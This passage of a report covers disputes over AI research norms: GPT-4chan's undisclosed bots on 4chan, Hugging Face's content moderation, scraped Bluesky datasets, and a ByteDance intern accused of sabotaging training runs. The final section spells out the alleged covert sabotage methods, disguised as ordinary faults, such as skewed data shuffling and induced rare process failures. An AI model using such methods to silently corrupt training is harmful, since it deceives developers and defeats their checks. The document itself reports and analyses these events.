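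Kilcher then connected the model to /pol/, where ten bots wrote about 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything posted on the board. He didn't tell the other users that a program was writing. They noticed the unusual number of posts, and some opened threads to work out who was behind them. Some suspected a government agent or a team of people, while others doubted it was a bot because the posts didn't read like one. Users eventually identified the bots by their empty posts. People on 4chan often post a picture without any words, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture. Users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had switched his off.

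Kilcher then published the model on Hugging Face, along with code for running it on a server and a website where anyone could try it. Andrey Kurenkov reported in The Gradient (2022) that people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked it. Kilcher kept the bots' code private. In his notes on the model, he warned that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits on its scope and impact, though his own bots had just written a tenth of the posts on a public board.

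### Objections to training, posting and publishing

Hardly anyone objected to the training alone. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user called KCramer could understand training a model on 4chan and testing it, but not letting it write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Other researchers had already built programs that generate hate speech, mainly to improve the filters that detect it. Kurenkov notes that none of the projects he found had released a model trained to generate hate speech. Antonis Papasavva, first author of the paper that introduced Kilcher's dataset, signed the statement against Kilcher, so he evidently saw a difference between studying these posts and adding to them.

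The bots drew the strongest criticism. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, called them an experiment on people who had not consented, on a forum that many teenagers use. Kilcher told The Verge that the project was a "prank" and that people on /pol/ expect both bots and vile language. He said the worst they had suffered was wondering why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. Some defenders said that research ethics did not apply to a YouTube video.

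That last defence is weak. Kilcher recorded the bots' conversations and offered the records to researchers. Messages that Kurenkov read on Kilcher's Discord server show that he had at first planned a paper treating the stunt as a kind of Turing test, which checks whether people can tell a machine from a human. Oakden-Rayner was probably right that no ethics board would have approved it in that form. But Kilcher did not need a board's approval, because the American Common Rule did not apply to a Swiss YouTuber's own project.

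How much harm the bots did is unclear. KCramer tried the public demo four times, got offensive text three times, and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, because the true rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought it "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge, which is true but hard to check. The bots probably changed few minds, since they added only a tenth more abuse to a board already full of it.

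The argument about publishing the model was mainly about whether it made new harms possible. Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He got no example, but the model had been public for only three days. Another critic compared him to a polluter who asks to see the lung cancer his smoke has caused.

Kurenkov argued that the release saved a would-be harasser a lot of work, because it supplied a finished model and instructions for running it. Kilcher replied that most websites require accounts, that 4chan had blocked him, and that he had not released the posting software. Both arguments have some force, since a harasser would still have had to write a bot but would no longer have needed to know anything about machine learning.

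Kilcher also claimed a scientific benefit, because GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Kurenkov explained why this means little. The questions tend to elicit common false answers, so GPT-3 and GPT-J do worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. Suppose each question has four options and a model that repeats misconceptions gets 20% right. If further training damages what it has learned, its score will rise towards the 25% expected from random guessing, even though it has lost knowledge. When models write their own answers, the test counts a true but irrelevant reply as truthful. Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the test might be at fault.

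### Hugging Face makes up its rules

Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before he uploaded the model. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, confirmed this on Twitter and said that the company's tool for restricting access had not been ready. He wrote that the staff should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Kilcher could also have waited on his own, or sent the model only to researchers who emailed him, as he did with the records of the bots' conversations.

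About three days after the upload Clément Delangue, the chief executive, joined the discussion on the model's page. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. This fits with Tunstall's account if Kilcher had mentioned only the release. Hugging Face then changed its position twice in quick succession:

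1. It kept the model online on two conditions. The notes and the video had to warn clearly about its problems, and the demo on the page had to stay off. Delangue cited the TruthfulQA result as one reason for keeping it.
2. Users objected that the demo was the lesser danger, because a person who downloads the model can generate thousands of posts automatically. On 7 June the company rushed out a feature called *gating*, which lets a model's page restrict who can download the files.
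3. Soon afterwards it blocked access completely.

By then the copies were out of its control. One user had put the model on the Internet Archive and the accompanying files on GitHub, and others shared links on Twitter, Reddit and Kilcher's Discord server. Gating a model after anyone has been able to download it for four days achieves much less than gating it from the start. Suppose each person who downloads a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reposting it. With 1,400 downloaders, the chance that at least one reposts it is 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75%. With 100 approved researchers, it is about 10%.

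*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of sites that host AI models, opens with GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy at the time. Its 2021 terms of service let it remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern, but Kilcher had no rule to check in advance for what it would accept. The company's staff had to decide in public what to do about the model while people kept downloading it.

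Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than pictures or posts because they are both content and tools. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but a model's output depends on what people ask of it, and the same model could help detect hate speech or spread it. They also point out that sites that host models fell into a gap between European laws on online platforms and the planned law on AI, neither of which was written with them in mind.

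### The statement by Liang and Reich

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political theorist there, circulated their statement on 21 June. It was about 200 words long and named Kilcher. They began by conceding that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying large language models responsibly. They then called his deployment of the bots "a clear example of irresponsible practice", one that met no test of reasonableness, and concluded that his actions "deserve censure".

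One objection is that Kilcher cannot have broken a norm if none existed, just as courts do not punish people for things that were legal when they did them. Liang and Reich could answer that a community with no agreed rule for hard cases can still recognise an easy one. They could also point to norms much older than language models, such as obtaining consent before experimenting on people. Their statement accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech. It focused on the bots, where the case against Kilcher was strongest, and said almost nothing about the upload to Hugging Face. Norms were least settled on the upload, since Hugging Face itself had taken three different positions within days.

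Liang and Reich did not say which norm the bots had broken. They mentioned the deception, the hateful content and the number of posts, and noted that people had linked /pol/ to white-supremacist violence such as the shooting in Buffalo, New York, a month earlier. Another researcher could not tell from this whether the bots would still have been unacceptable if they had identified themselves, or if they had made a hundred posts instead of 30,000. The statement was meant to deter others, and it would have been more useful if it had made this clear. The omission is a little surprising, because Liang's research centre at Stanford had called for community norms on releasing such models only the month before.

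The statement had far fewer signatures than the letter about predicting criminality from faces, but more of them came from leaders in machine learning. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, research managers at Meta and DeepMind, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, and Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. These people hire researchers and review papers, so their disapproval could harm Kilcher more than that of strangers. Kurenkov also signed. He published his account before the statement appeared, but he was already one of Kilcher's critics by then.

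Liang and Reich asked people only to sign the statement. They made no demands of YouTube, the host or Kilcher, and Hugging Face had already blocked the model. Unlike the letter to Springer, the statement therefore cannot be judged a success or failure by whether anyone complied.

### Was it a mob?

Some of Kilcher's supporters thought the field was ganging up on an outsider. Before the statement, one wrote on Twitter that they hoped the "safety people" would not bully and silence independent researchers. The worry is reasonable, because many of the signatories worked for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have far more influence than one YouTuber over the models people use. A company's press office can handle such criticism, but anyone who looks Kilcher up will see the word "censure" beside his name.

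However, Kilcher had an audience of his own, which seems to have reacted mostly favourably. His video had 143,000 views by the time Kurenkov wrote about it, making it his fifth most popular. Messages on his Discord server show that he had to some extent expected AI ethics researchers to object, and a few days after the release he tweeted that they were just angry because he had "Rick rolled" them, meaning that he had tricked them for fun. He did not run advertisements on the video, but attention benefits a YouTuber in other ways. Kurenkov concluded that criticising the person does little good if they expected or even wanted the controversy. He also thought that Kilcher and his fans would see themselves as victims of "cancellation" and stop listening.

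People were able to change Leahy's mind privately in 2019 because he announced his plans before carrying them out. Kilcher's critics learned of the bots only after he had switched them off. The Hugging Face staff he told about the release were in the best position to talk him out of it, but they let it go ahead.

Oakden-Rayner may have suffered more than Kilcher did. She had alerted a Hugging Face researcher to the model on the day the video came out and had led the criticism on Twitter. On 9 June she posted a summary of the messages she had received, many of them transphobic or otherwise hateful, and described them as a consequence of speaking out. Kilcher condemned the messages and had never asked anyone to abuse her. But he had been complaining to his many followers that she would not answer his question, and an argument with a popular YouTuber exposes the other person to the most abusive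 members of the audience.

Harassment like this weakens informal sanctions, because they rely on volunteers. Everyone in a field benefits when someone objects to bad conduct, but the first person to object suffers most of the consequences. If that person gets a week of abuse, the next has a good reason to keep quiet. Anonymous conference reviewers don't face this problem. A joint statement also offers some protection, since it is harder to harass 360 people than one. The number of signatures looked like bullying to Kilcher's supporters, but it also made the statement safer to sign, especially for the many students on the list. The statement came too late to protect Oakden-Rayner, who had spoken up more than two weeks earlier.

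### Kilcher since 2022

The censure doesn't seem to have damaged Kilcher's career much. He later helped lead OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Thousands of people wrote and rated example conversations for it, and the paper describing the conversations, with Kilcher as second author, appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. His Hugging Face profile, still active in November 2026, lists OpenAssistant among his organisations and GPT-4chan among his models.

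The profile also lists "totally-harmless-model", from August 2022, which Kilcher made to show viewers that opening a stranger's model file can run hidden code on their computer. It was also provocative, but this time he was warning people about a real security problem and did not test it on anyone without their knowledge.

There is no public record of Kilcher running disguised bots again. This is only weak evidence that the criticism deterred him, because he had already made his video and a repeat would have been less novel. In the exchanges that Kurenkov and Mellor describe, he never publicly accepted that running the bots had been wrong. The only sanction that constrained him was Hugging Face's block on one file. The company did not close his account.

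### Hugging Face writes a policy

Hugging Face published its first content policy in August 2022, two months after the affair. It had clear guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback. Gorwa and Veale trace the real change to June 2023, when the company listed the kinds of content it would restrict, whether written by people or stored in a model, including content that promotes discrimination or hate speech. The company also said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it.

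GPT-4chan would probably have failed this test. In 2022 Kilcher argued that his bots were irrelevant to the Hugging Face page because the site only stored the model and played no part in the experiment. The 2023 rules allowed the company to consider the bots even though they had posted elsewhere.

Hugging Face also enforces the licences that developers attach to their models. It has promoted a family of licences called OpenRAIL, which forbid certain uses, including attempts to predict criminality. In 2023 the company removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing, on the grounds that the licence of the underlying software banned political activities. The software developer's licence clause in effect became a speech rule for Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would consider such a song legitimate satire, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing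 AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of President Biden stayed up.

### Harmful uploads in 2025 and 2026

The policy has been much harder to apply across Hugging Face than to one famous model. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. People had used many of these models to make pornography of women without their consent. Users organised on Discord to save the models, and that July 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up what each one was. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so up to a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face within a couple of months.

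Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy explicitly banned sexual content made without consent, but not models of real people, and a model's page may not show what people do with the model. A moderator searching for celebrities' names would have found nothing, but one using the uploaders' own index could have removed the files one by one.

The site also hosts web applications called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design*, published by the watchdog AI Forensics in July 2026, reported on image-editing Spaces that undress people in photographs. The researchers tested nine highly ranked ones with a photograph of a clothed woman and a six-word instruction, and seven followed the instruction. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced. The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them as tools for sexual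 content, and recorded what visitors asked for. Of all requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue two days after the report appeared. According to her letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but had said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried and how many tools it had removed. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, had referred the matter to the European Commission, the police's reporting service and the media regulator.

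Hugging Face's defence is partly fair. The site has more than 3 million models, and checking each for ten minutes would take one moderator about 280 working years. But the most popular tools do most of the damage, and a moderator could check nine of those in an afternoon. Hugging Face could also refuse to feature image editors that have no filter, which would shift the work to their developers.

Hugging Face's rules have at least become stricter. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a copy from August, requires anyone who uploads a model to first take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Enforcement is still patchy. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model its maker had marketed for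 cyberattacks. In July the site had held more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safety filters had been removed, and many were still there in November.

GPT-4chan came down quickly because a well-known person had advertised it and other researchers complained. An anonymous uploader who gives a model a dull name and tells people about it elsewhere is much less likely to have it removed, even if it does more harm.

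### The sale to NVIDIA

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the company that makes these decisions, for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use NVIDIA's chips. The sale has not gone through. EconoTimes (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, that it still needed regulators' approval.

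The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The purchase would also give NVIDIA the final say over which models Hugging Face removes. NVIDIA is the largest contributor of open models to the site, so it would be enforcing the rules on its own uploads. Huang listed safety among the things NVIDIA could help improve, and announced no change to the content policy.

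## The Bluesky dataset and its larger copies, 2024

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, published a dataset of a million posts from the social network Bluesky on the company's site without asking the people who wrote them. He received hundreds of angry replies, and within about a day he removed the dataset and apologised. Other people then uploaded much larger collections of Bluesky posts to the same site, partly to mock the objectors.

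### A million posts and their authors

Bluesky looks much like X, but it broadcasts every post through an open feed, the "firehose", which any programmer can read. Van Strien collected his million posts from this feed. 404 Media reported that each post came with its time of posting and its author. The dataset identified authors by DID (decentralised identifier), a permanent code that belongs to one account. According to Candid.Technology's *One million Bluesky public posts released on Hugging Face*, a search tool let people find a user by DID.

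Van Strien suggested uses such as training language models and studying content moderation. He ruled out extracting personal information and building automated posting systems, such as the bots Yannic Kilcher had run on 4chan.

404 Media published its story that evening. Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) dates the removal to the next day. Van Strien wrote that he had wanted to support people building tools for Bluesky, but that his approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection".

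Van Strien left the dataset's page open for comments. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, the user tobiasdrundridge wrote that the objection had nothing to do with law or copyright, and that it was unpleasant "to be treated like a resource". Van Strien replied that he had gone about it in the wrong way and that letting people decide for themselves could be very valuable. According to CosmicOcean, in *Ethical issue(s)*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, and its principal ethicist, Giada Pistilli, also called the upload a mistake.

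*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* points out that many of the objectors had left X because it was training AI on their posts. In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, the machine learning writer Yan looked through the profiles of van Strien's critics and noticed two groups. Some were artists, writers and musicians who opposed AI, and others posted adult material and may have feared copies they could not delete. Together they made up only 10–20% of the critics, and most of the rest seemed to be ordinary users.

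### Larger copies within days

The first new collections appeared within 24 hours. The following week, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* described three and reported at least six more on Hugging Face.

| Posts | Publisher | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Daniel van Strien | Machine learning research; removed within about a day |
| 2 million | Alpine Dale | Training and research, and "for you to have fun :)" |
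| 8 million | Alim Maasoglu | A sample for researchers and developers |
| 298 million | An anonymous user | None; an invented dialogue told objectors not to post |

404 Media saw a *Streisand effect* on Bluesky, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. Van Strien's announcement and apology both went viral, and the quarrel spread to X, where some users enjoyed provoking the people who had complained.

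Suppose that one person in 100,000 who hears about such a quarrel can and wants to upload a copy out of spite. There is about a 10% chance that anyone will if 10,000 people hear about it, but about ten people will if a million do. The objectors ended up worse off, because any given post was about 300 times as likely to be in the largest copy as in the one van Strien deleted, assuming both collections drew evenly on the same pool of posts.

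Some copies were jokes, but Maasoglu's description reads like a sincere offer to researchers. Van Strien had shown how easy it was to make a collection. Six months earlier, researchers had published 235 million Bluesky posts from more than 4 million users, or 81% of all accounts at the time, but 404 Media noted that they had anonymised the data and explained how to ask for exclusion.

### Why the anger moved only van Strien

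Alpine Dale heard much the same complaints as van Strien. In *Opt-out form?*, Delangue, writing as clem, asked whether Dale would add a form for people who wanted their posts removed. Dale answered that users could submit a corrected version of the file, with proof that the posts were theirs. Dale saw no legal obligation to do more and would not "spend all day manually removing every offended user". One critic objected that most people have no idea how to do this. When a sympathiser mentioned harassment, Dale replied, "All in good sport!" Yan reports that Bluesky suspended Dale's account and then restored it. Bluesky had no control over the file, which was on another company's site.

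Disapproval hurts most when it comes from people whose good opinion one wants. Van Strien had announced the dataset on Bluesky under his own name, saying it would help users there. His employer often talks about responsible AI, and its chief executive agreed with the critics. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* contrasts AI developers, who commonly take whatever they can read, with people on open social networks, who expect others to ask. Van Strien belonged to both groups and accepted the second group's rule once its members explained it. Dale and the anonymous uploader did not, and angry replies may even have encouraged them.

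The pile-on therefore took down the collection whose publisher had listed forbidden uses and was willing to discuss changes, while those whose publishers cared least stayed up. Similarly, Connor Leahy had wanted the respect of people worried about AI safety and listened to them, while Kilcher had half expected to annoy his critics.

Hugging Face could have deleted the copies. Its policy had banned several kinds of harmful content since 2023, but Delangue only asked Dale for an opt-out. CosmicOcean thought that the chief executive's opinion of the original "should matter if nothing else does". Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, said she was trying to address as much as she could. In Delangue's thread, one user argued in French that the host must act when an uploader refuses a valid request, and another had filed a copyright complaint. Deletion would have made the posts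 harder to find, but one commenter had already mentioned a torrent, which lets people share files directly between their computers. Copies of GPT-4chan had spread beyond Hugging Face's control in much the same way.

### Consent for public posts

Defenders of the datasets argued that Bluesky's users had chosen an open network. The AT Protocol, on which Bluesky runs, had no private posts, and anyone could collect the data in a few hours. One defender compared the objectors to someone who is filmed in a public park and later wants the television station to erase the footage. Another argued that open datasets help researchers outside the big companies, and that these companies collect such data anyway without telling anyone.

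The objectors replied that being able to take something doesn't make it right. One asked whether it would be acceptable to record everyone's conversations in a park. Others pointed out that under Bluesky's terms users own their posts and license them to Bluesky, not to Hugging Face.

The objectors' better argument concerns deletion. People who post in public accept that strangers will read their posts and perhaps take screenshots. On Bluesky they can delete a post later, but a copy in a stranger's dataset stays there unless the stranger agrees to remove it. Someone who came out as gay online and then got a hostile employer might care a lot about this difference. The argument works even if the post was never private. It is weaker against research that keeps no names, and reading existing posts is a much smaller intrusion than deceiving people, as researchers did to Reddit users in 2025.

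Bluesky had a setting that let users ask apps to hide their posts from people who had not logged in. A commenter complained that Dale's collection included users who had turned this setting on. Another replied that only Bluesky's own app had to obey it. That is correct, but Dale could still have left those users out.

Two American universities waived the consent requirement for *A Blue Start* (2025), a dataset about who follows whom on Bluesky. Its creators said that contacting every user would arguably have put people's privacy at greater risk than collecting public data. They hid the users' DIDs (account identifiers) and shortened timestamps to the date. The makers of *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset for training models to imitate social media users, provided a public form for requesting removal and restricted use to research.

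Both teams were more careful than van Strien had been. They may have learned from his experience, but ordinary academic practice could also explain their precautions, since the 235-million-post collection already had similar ones before then. Hiding identifiers protects people less when a dataset includes the full text of their posts, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and may find its author.

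### The unsettled law

Many commenters thought the copies were illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It covers information about identifiable people, so a post with its author's permanent code would normally count. But Neil Brown, an internet lawyer, told 404 Media that handling Europeans' data doesn't by itself bring a person under the regulation. Whether it applies also depends on where that person and the people in the data are.

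Brown thought that, if the regulation does apply, making data public doesn't make it "fair game", though he expected others to disagree. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A publisher could claim a legitimate interest instead, but would then have to weigh it against the interests of the people in the data. The law makes some allowances for research if researchers take precautions such as removing names. Van Strien's stated purpose fits these allowances better than "for you to have fun" does, but he had not removed the identifiers.

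One of the dataset's defenders cited a German case that the photographer Robert Kneschke had brought against LAION, a non-profit that compiles huge lists of images for training AI. A Hamburg court had ruled for LAION that September. But the case concerned copyright in a photograph, so it doesn't settle whether a stranger may publish posts with their authors' identifiers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of opt-outs from AI training, lists a December 2025 appeal judgment in the case and a further appeal pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

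### Abuse and blocklists

Yan reports that some of the replies to van Strien contained insults, calls for legal action and death threats. Bluesky lets users share lists of accounts that others can block all at once, and users put many Hugging Face employees, as well as Yan, on lists of AI supporters. Yan then started a list of abusive anti-AI accounts. One account on that list shared it with its roughly 20,000 followers, and hostile comments followed, even under a Thanksgiving message.

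Yan quotes several people who work on AI and were put off Bluesky by the abuse. One was pausing their participation, and another had been curious about the site but no longer wanted to join. These few quotations don't show how many researchers left, and Yan adds that others stayed to explain their work.

If many researchers did leave Bluesky, the objectors also lost some influence over them. Van Strien listened partly because he was on the site, wanted to be useful there and could read what people thought of him. A researcher who has blocked the critics, or been blocked by them, can still download everyone's posts from the firehose.

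### Datasets that people used after their withdrawal

Even without malicious copies, removing a dataset doesn't stop people from using it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened to three datasets of pictures of people. Critics had objected to how two of these were collected and used, and their creators withdrew them in April 2019. One was MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces. The other was DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people walking around Duke University, which its creators had filmed outdoors and published without protections, against their ethics board's guidelines.

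The team listed the papers that cited each dataset or its *derivatives*, the datasets and models that others had made from it. It then read a sample of 946 papers across all three datasets and recorded which ones had used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
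| Where the pictures were still available | Two file-sharing and archive sites, five derived datasets | Two derived datasets |

The samples covered about a fifth of the papers, so the 127 uses suggest about 640 in 2020, the year after the withdrawals. The real number was probably higher, because the team could not find every derivative, but some of these researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawals. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier count by the same team, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of which used derived versions.

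Peng and colleagues give two main reasons. Copies of the pictures had already spread and remained after the original was deleted, and nobody had clearly told researchers to stop using them. Microsoft replaced its web page with filler text and told a journalist that the research challenge was over. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised, but not on the dataset's own page, which stopped working. A student who found a derived version two years later could easily not have known anything was wrong.

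Licences didn't help much either. Microsoft had limited the use of its pictures to non-commercial research, but only three of 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on them applied the same restriction.

Peng and colleagues recommended that creators say plainly when and why they withdraw a dataset, and that conferences require authors to check for withdrawals. NeurIPS's list of withdrawn datasets does much of this. But the team assumed that creators and researchers were willing to co-operate, and explicitly left out "callous or malicious users". A clear notice would probably have persuaded many of the people still using DukeMTMC to stop, but it would not have stopped the person who uploaded 298 million posts with a joke mocking the objectors.

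Some later evidence is more encouraging. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M in a December 2022 search, compared with Peng and colleagues' 21. But the later team used a simple web search for the dataset's name, which would miss a model whose page didn't mention it. The lower count could reflect a real drop or a less thorough search.

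Luccioni and Corry (2022) blamed the continued use of withdrawn datasets partly on poor records of when and why creators had removed them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reported that there was still no standard process for withdrawing datasets, that creators often withdrew them without explanation, and that peer-reviewed papers sometimes still used them afterward.

A dataset can still have influence through the models trained on it, even when nobody can download it any more. LAION took down LAION-5B, its list of links to 5 billion captioned images, in December 2023 after a researcher found that some led to child sexual abuse material. It published a version without those links in August 2024, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes the wide impact of models already trained on the original.

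Retracted scientific papers can also remain in AI training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimated that peS2o, a collection of research papers for training AI, contains about 12,000 retracted papers, and that about 79% of them carry no warning.

Some dataset creators now plan for withdrawals before they publish. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of faces and voices for research on deepfakes, will go only to verified academics who sign an agreement. Its creators will keep a list of recipients and require them to delete the recordings of any participant who withdraws. *HABIT* (2026), an openly licensed set of videos for training robots, promises to remove a person's recordings from its own sites within fourteen business days, and warns participants beforehand that it can't recall other people's copies. *BabelFake*'s approach gives participants more control,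 but it wouldn't work for Bluesky's posts, because anyone van Strien refused could have collected the same posts from the firehose.

### Bluesky's proposed consent signals

After the affair, Bluesky said it wanted to let users tell outside developers whether they consented. It compared the problem to robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages. Some AI companies ignore these requests.

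Gülen (2025), in *Is Bluesky really protecting your data or just playing the PR game*, reports that at a conference on 10 March 2025 Jay Graber, Bluesky's chief executive, described a plan to let users state separately whether they agreed to their posts being used for generative AI, copied to other social networks, included in bulk datasets and kept in public archives. Fediverse Report explains that the choices would apply to the whole account and default to "undefined", leaving anyone who wanted the data to decide what to do. Under this plan, van Strien would still have had to guess what users who never changed the setting wanted.

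Some users took the proposal as an invitation to AI companies. The writer Molly White thought this unfair, because companies were already collecting the posts and the signals would at least show who objected. But she also thought the signals were weak because they relied on collectors wanting to behave well. They would probably have been enough for van Strien, who was willing to let people decide, but Alpine Dale could have ignored them. Hugging Face could make the signals matter more by refusing bulk datasets that include people who have said no, which would be easy to check when a dataset lists its authors' DIDs.

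In 2026, the developer ngerakines still described the plan as a proposal and suggested an addition that would distinguish between training a model and looking up a post to answer a question. Users could also make exceptions, such as refusing every AI company but one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a similar vocabulary for the whole web.

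## A NeurIPS best-paper award and a sabotage accusation, 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Keyu Tian, whom it accused of sabotaging colleagues' research. That December NeurIPS gave a best-paper award to a paper with Tian as first author. An anonymous report urged the field to reconsider the award, but there is no sign that NeurIPS did. Tian admits stopping another intern's programs and denies the more serious charges. ByteDance's lawsuit against him was still open in October 2026.

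### ByteDance's accusation and lawsuit

Tian, a graduate student at Peking University, had interned at ByteDance since 2021, working on image generation. In October 2024, after rumours spread on WeChat, the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), ByteDance said that reports of 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated and that no commercial project had been harmed.

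In a notice to staff on 5 November, ByteDance said that a former intern surnamed Tian had written and altered code to attack a research project's training runs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. The company also informed his university and two business associations that campaign against fraud, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix.

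Later that month a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported that the company wanted 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it was unusual to sue an intern, and for such a large sum. ByteDance insiders told 凤凰网科技 that the company at first left the matter to the university, but sued because Tian kept blaming another intern and had complained to the police about false rumours. Tian now says he never blamed anyone else and went to the police to find out who was posting about him.

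The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that Tian must also forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan is just his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, and calls it fair. ByteDance has appealed.

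The court has not published its judgment, so its reasons for rejecting the larger claim are unclear. The judges may have thought that ByteDance had not proved its losses, or that a contract claim was the right way to deal with the case.

### Three versions of what happened

Tian gave his first full account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said that a new intern, whom he called A, had been taking colleagues' processors and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had not stopped this. Tian had GPT write a program that froze or stopped A's jobs. He described this as a naive kind of justice, admitted it was wrong, and said he had apologised to the team in a large online meeting in July 2024.

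Less than thirteen hours after the podcast, a statement of more than 10,000 characters appeared online, and five former colleagues vouched for it by name. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compared their version with Tian's and ByteDance's.

| | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About five times in about ten days |
| Target | A research project's training runs | LlamaGen, an image generator, then Goku, a video generator | A's programs only |
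| Method | Writing and altering code | Altering shared software and model files, stopping jobs, planting a backdoor | A program that froze or stopped jobs |
| Motive | Discontent over resources | Competition for processors | Anger at A's treatment of others |

The former colleagues say Tian disguised the sabotage as ordinary faults. One alleged change affected how training data reached the processors. Normally every processor shuffles the list of examples in the same way and then takes a different slice. According to the statement, Tian made each processor shuffle differently, so the slices overlapped. With 100 processors, each would miss a given example with probability 0.99, and all of them would miss it with probability 0.99^100. About 37% of the data would therefore drop out of each pass without causing an error message.

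Another alleged change made a processor act as if it did not belong to the group, with a probability between one in 2^18 and one in 2^21. If each processor ran the one-in-2^18 risk separately every time the group exchanged data, a job on 8 processors would fail about once in 33,000 exchanges, and a job on 1,000 about once in 260. Engineers would see a system that failed more often as it grew, which is common. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) cites Meta's report that Llama 3's training on 16,384 processors was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day.

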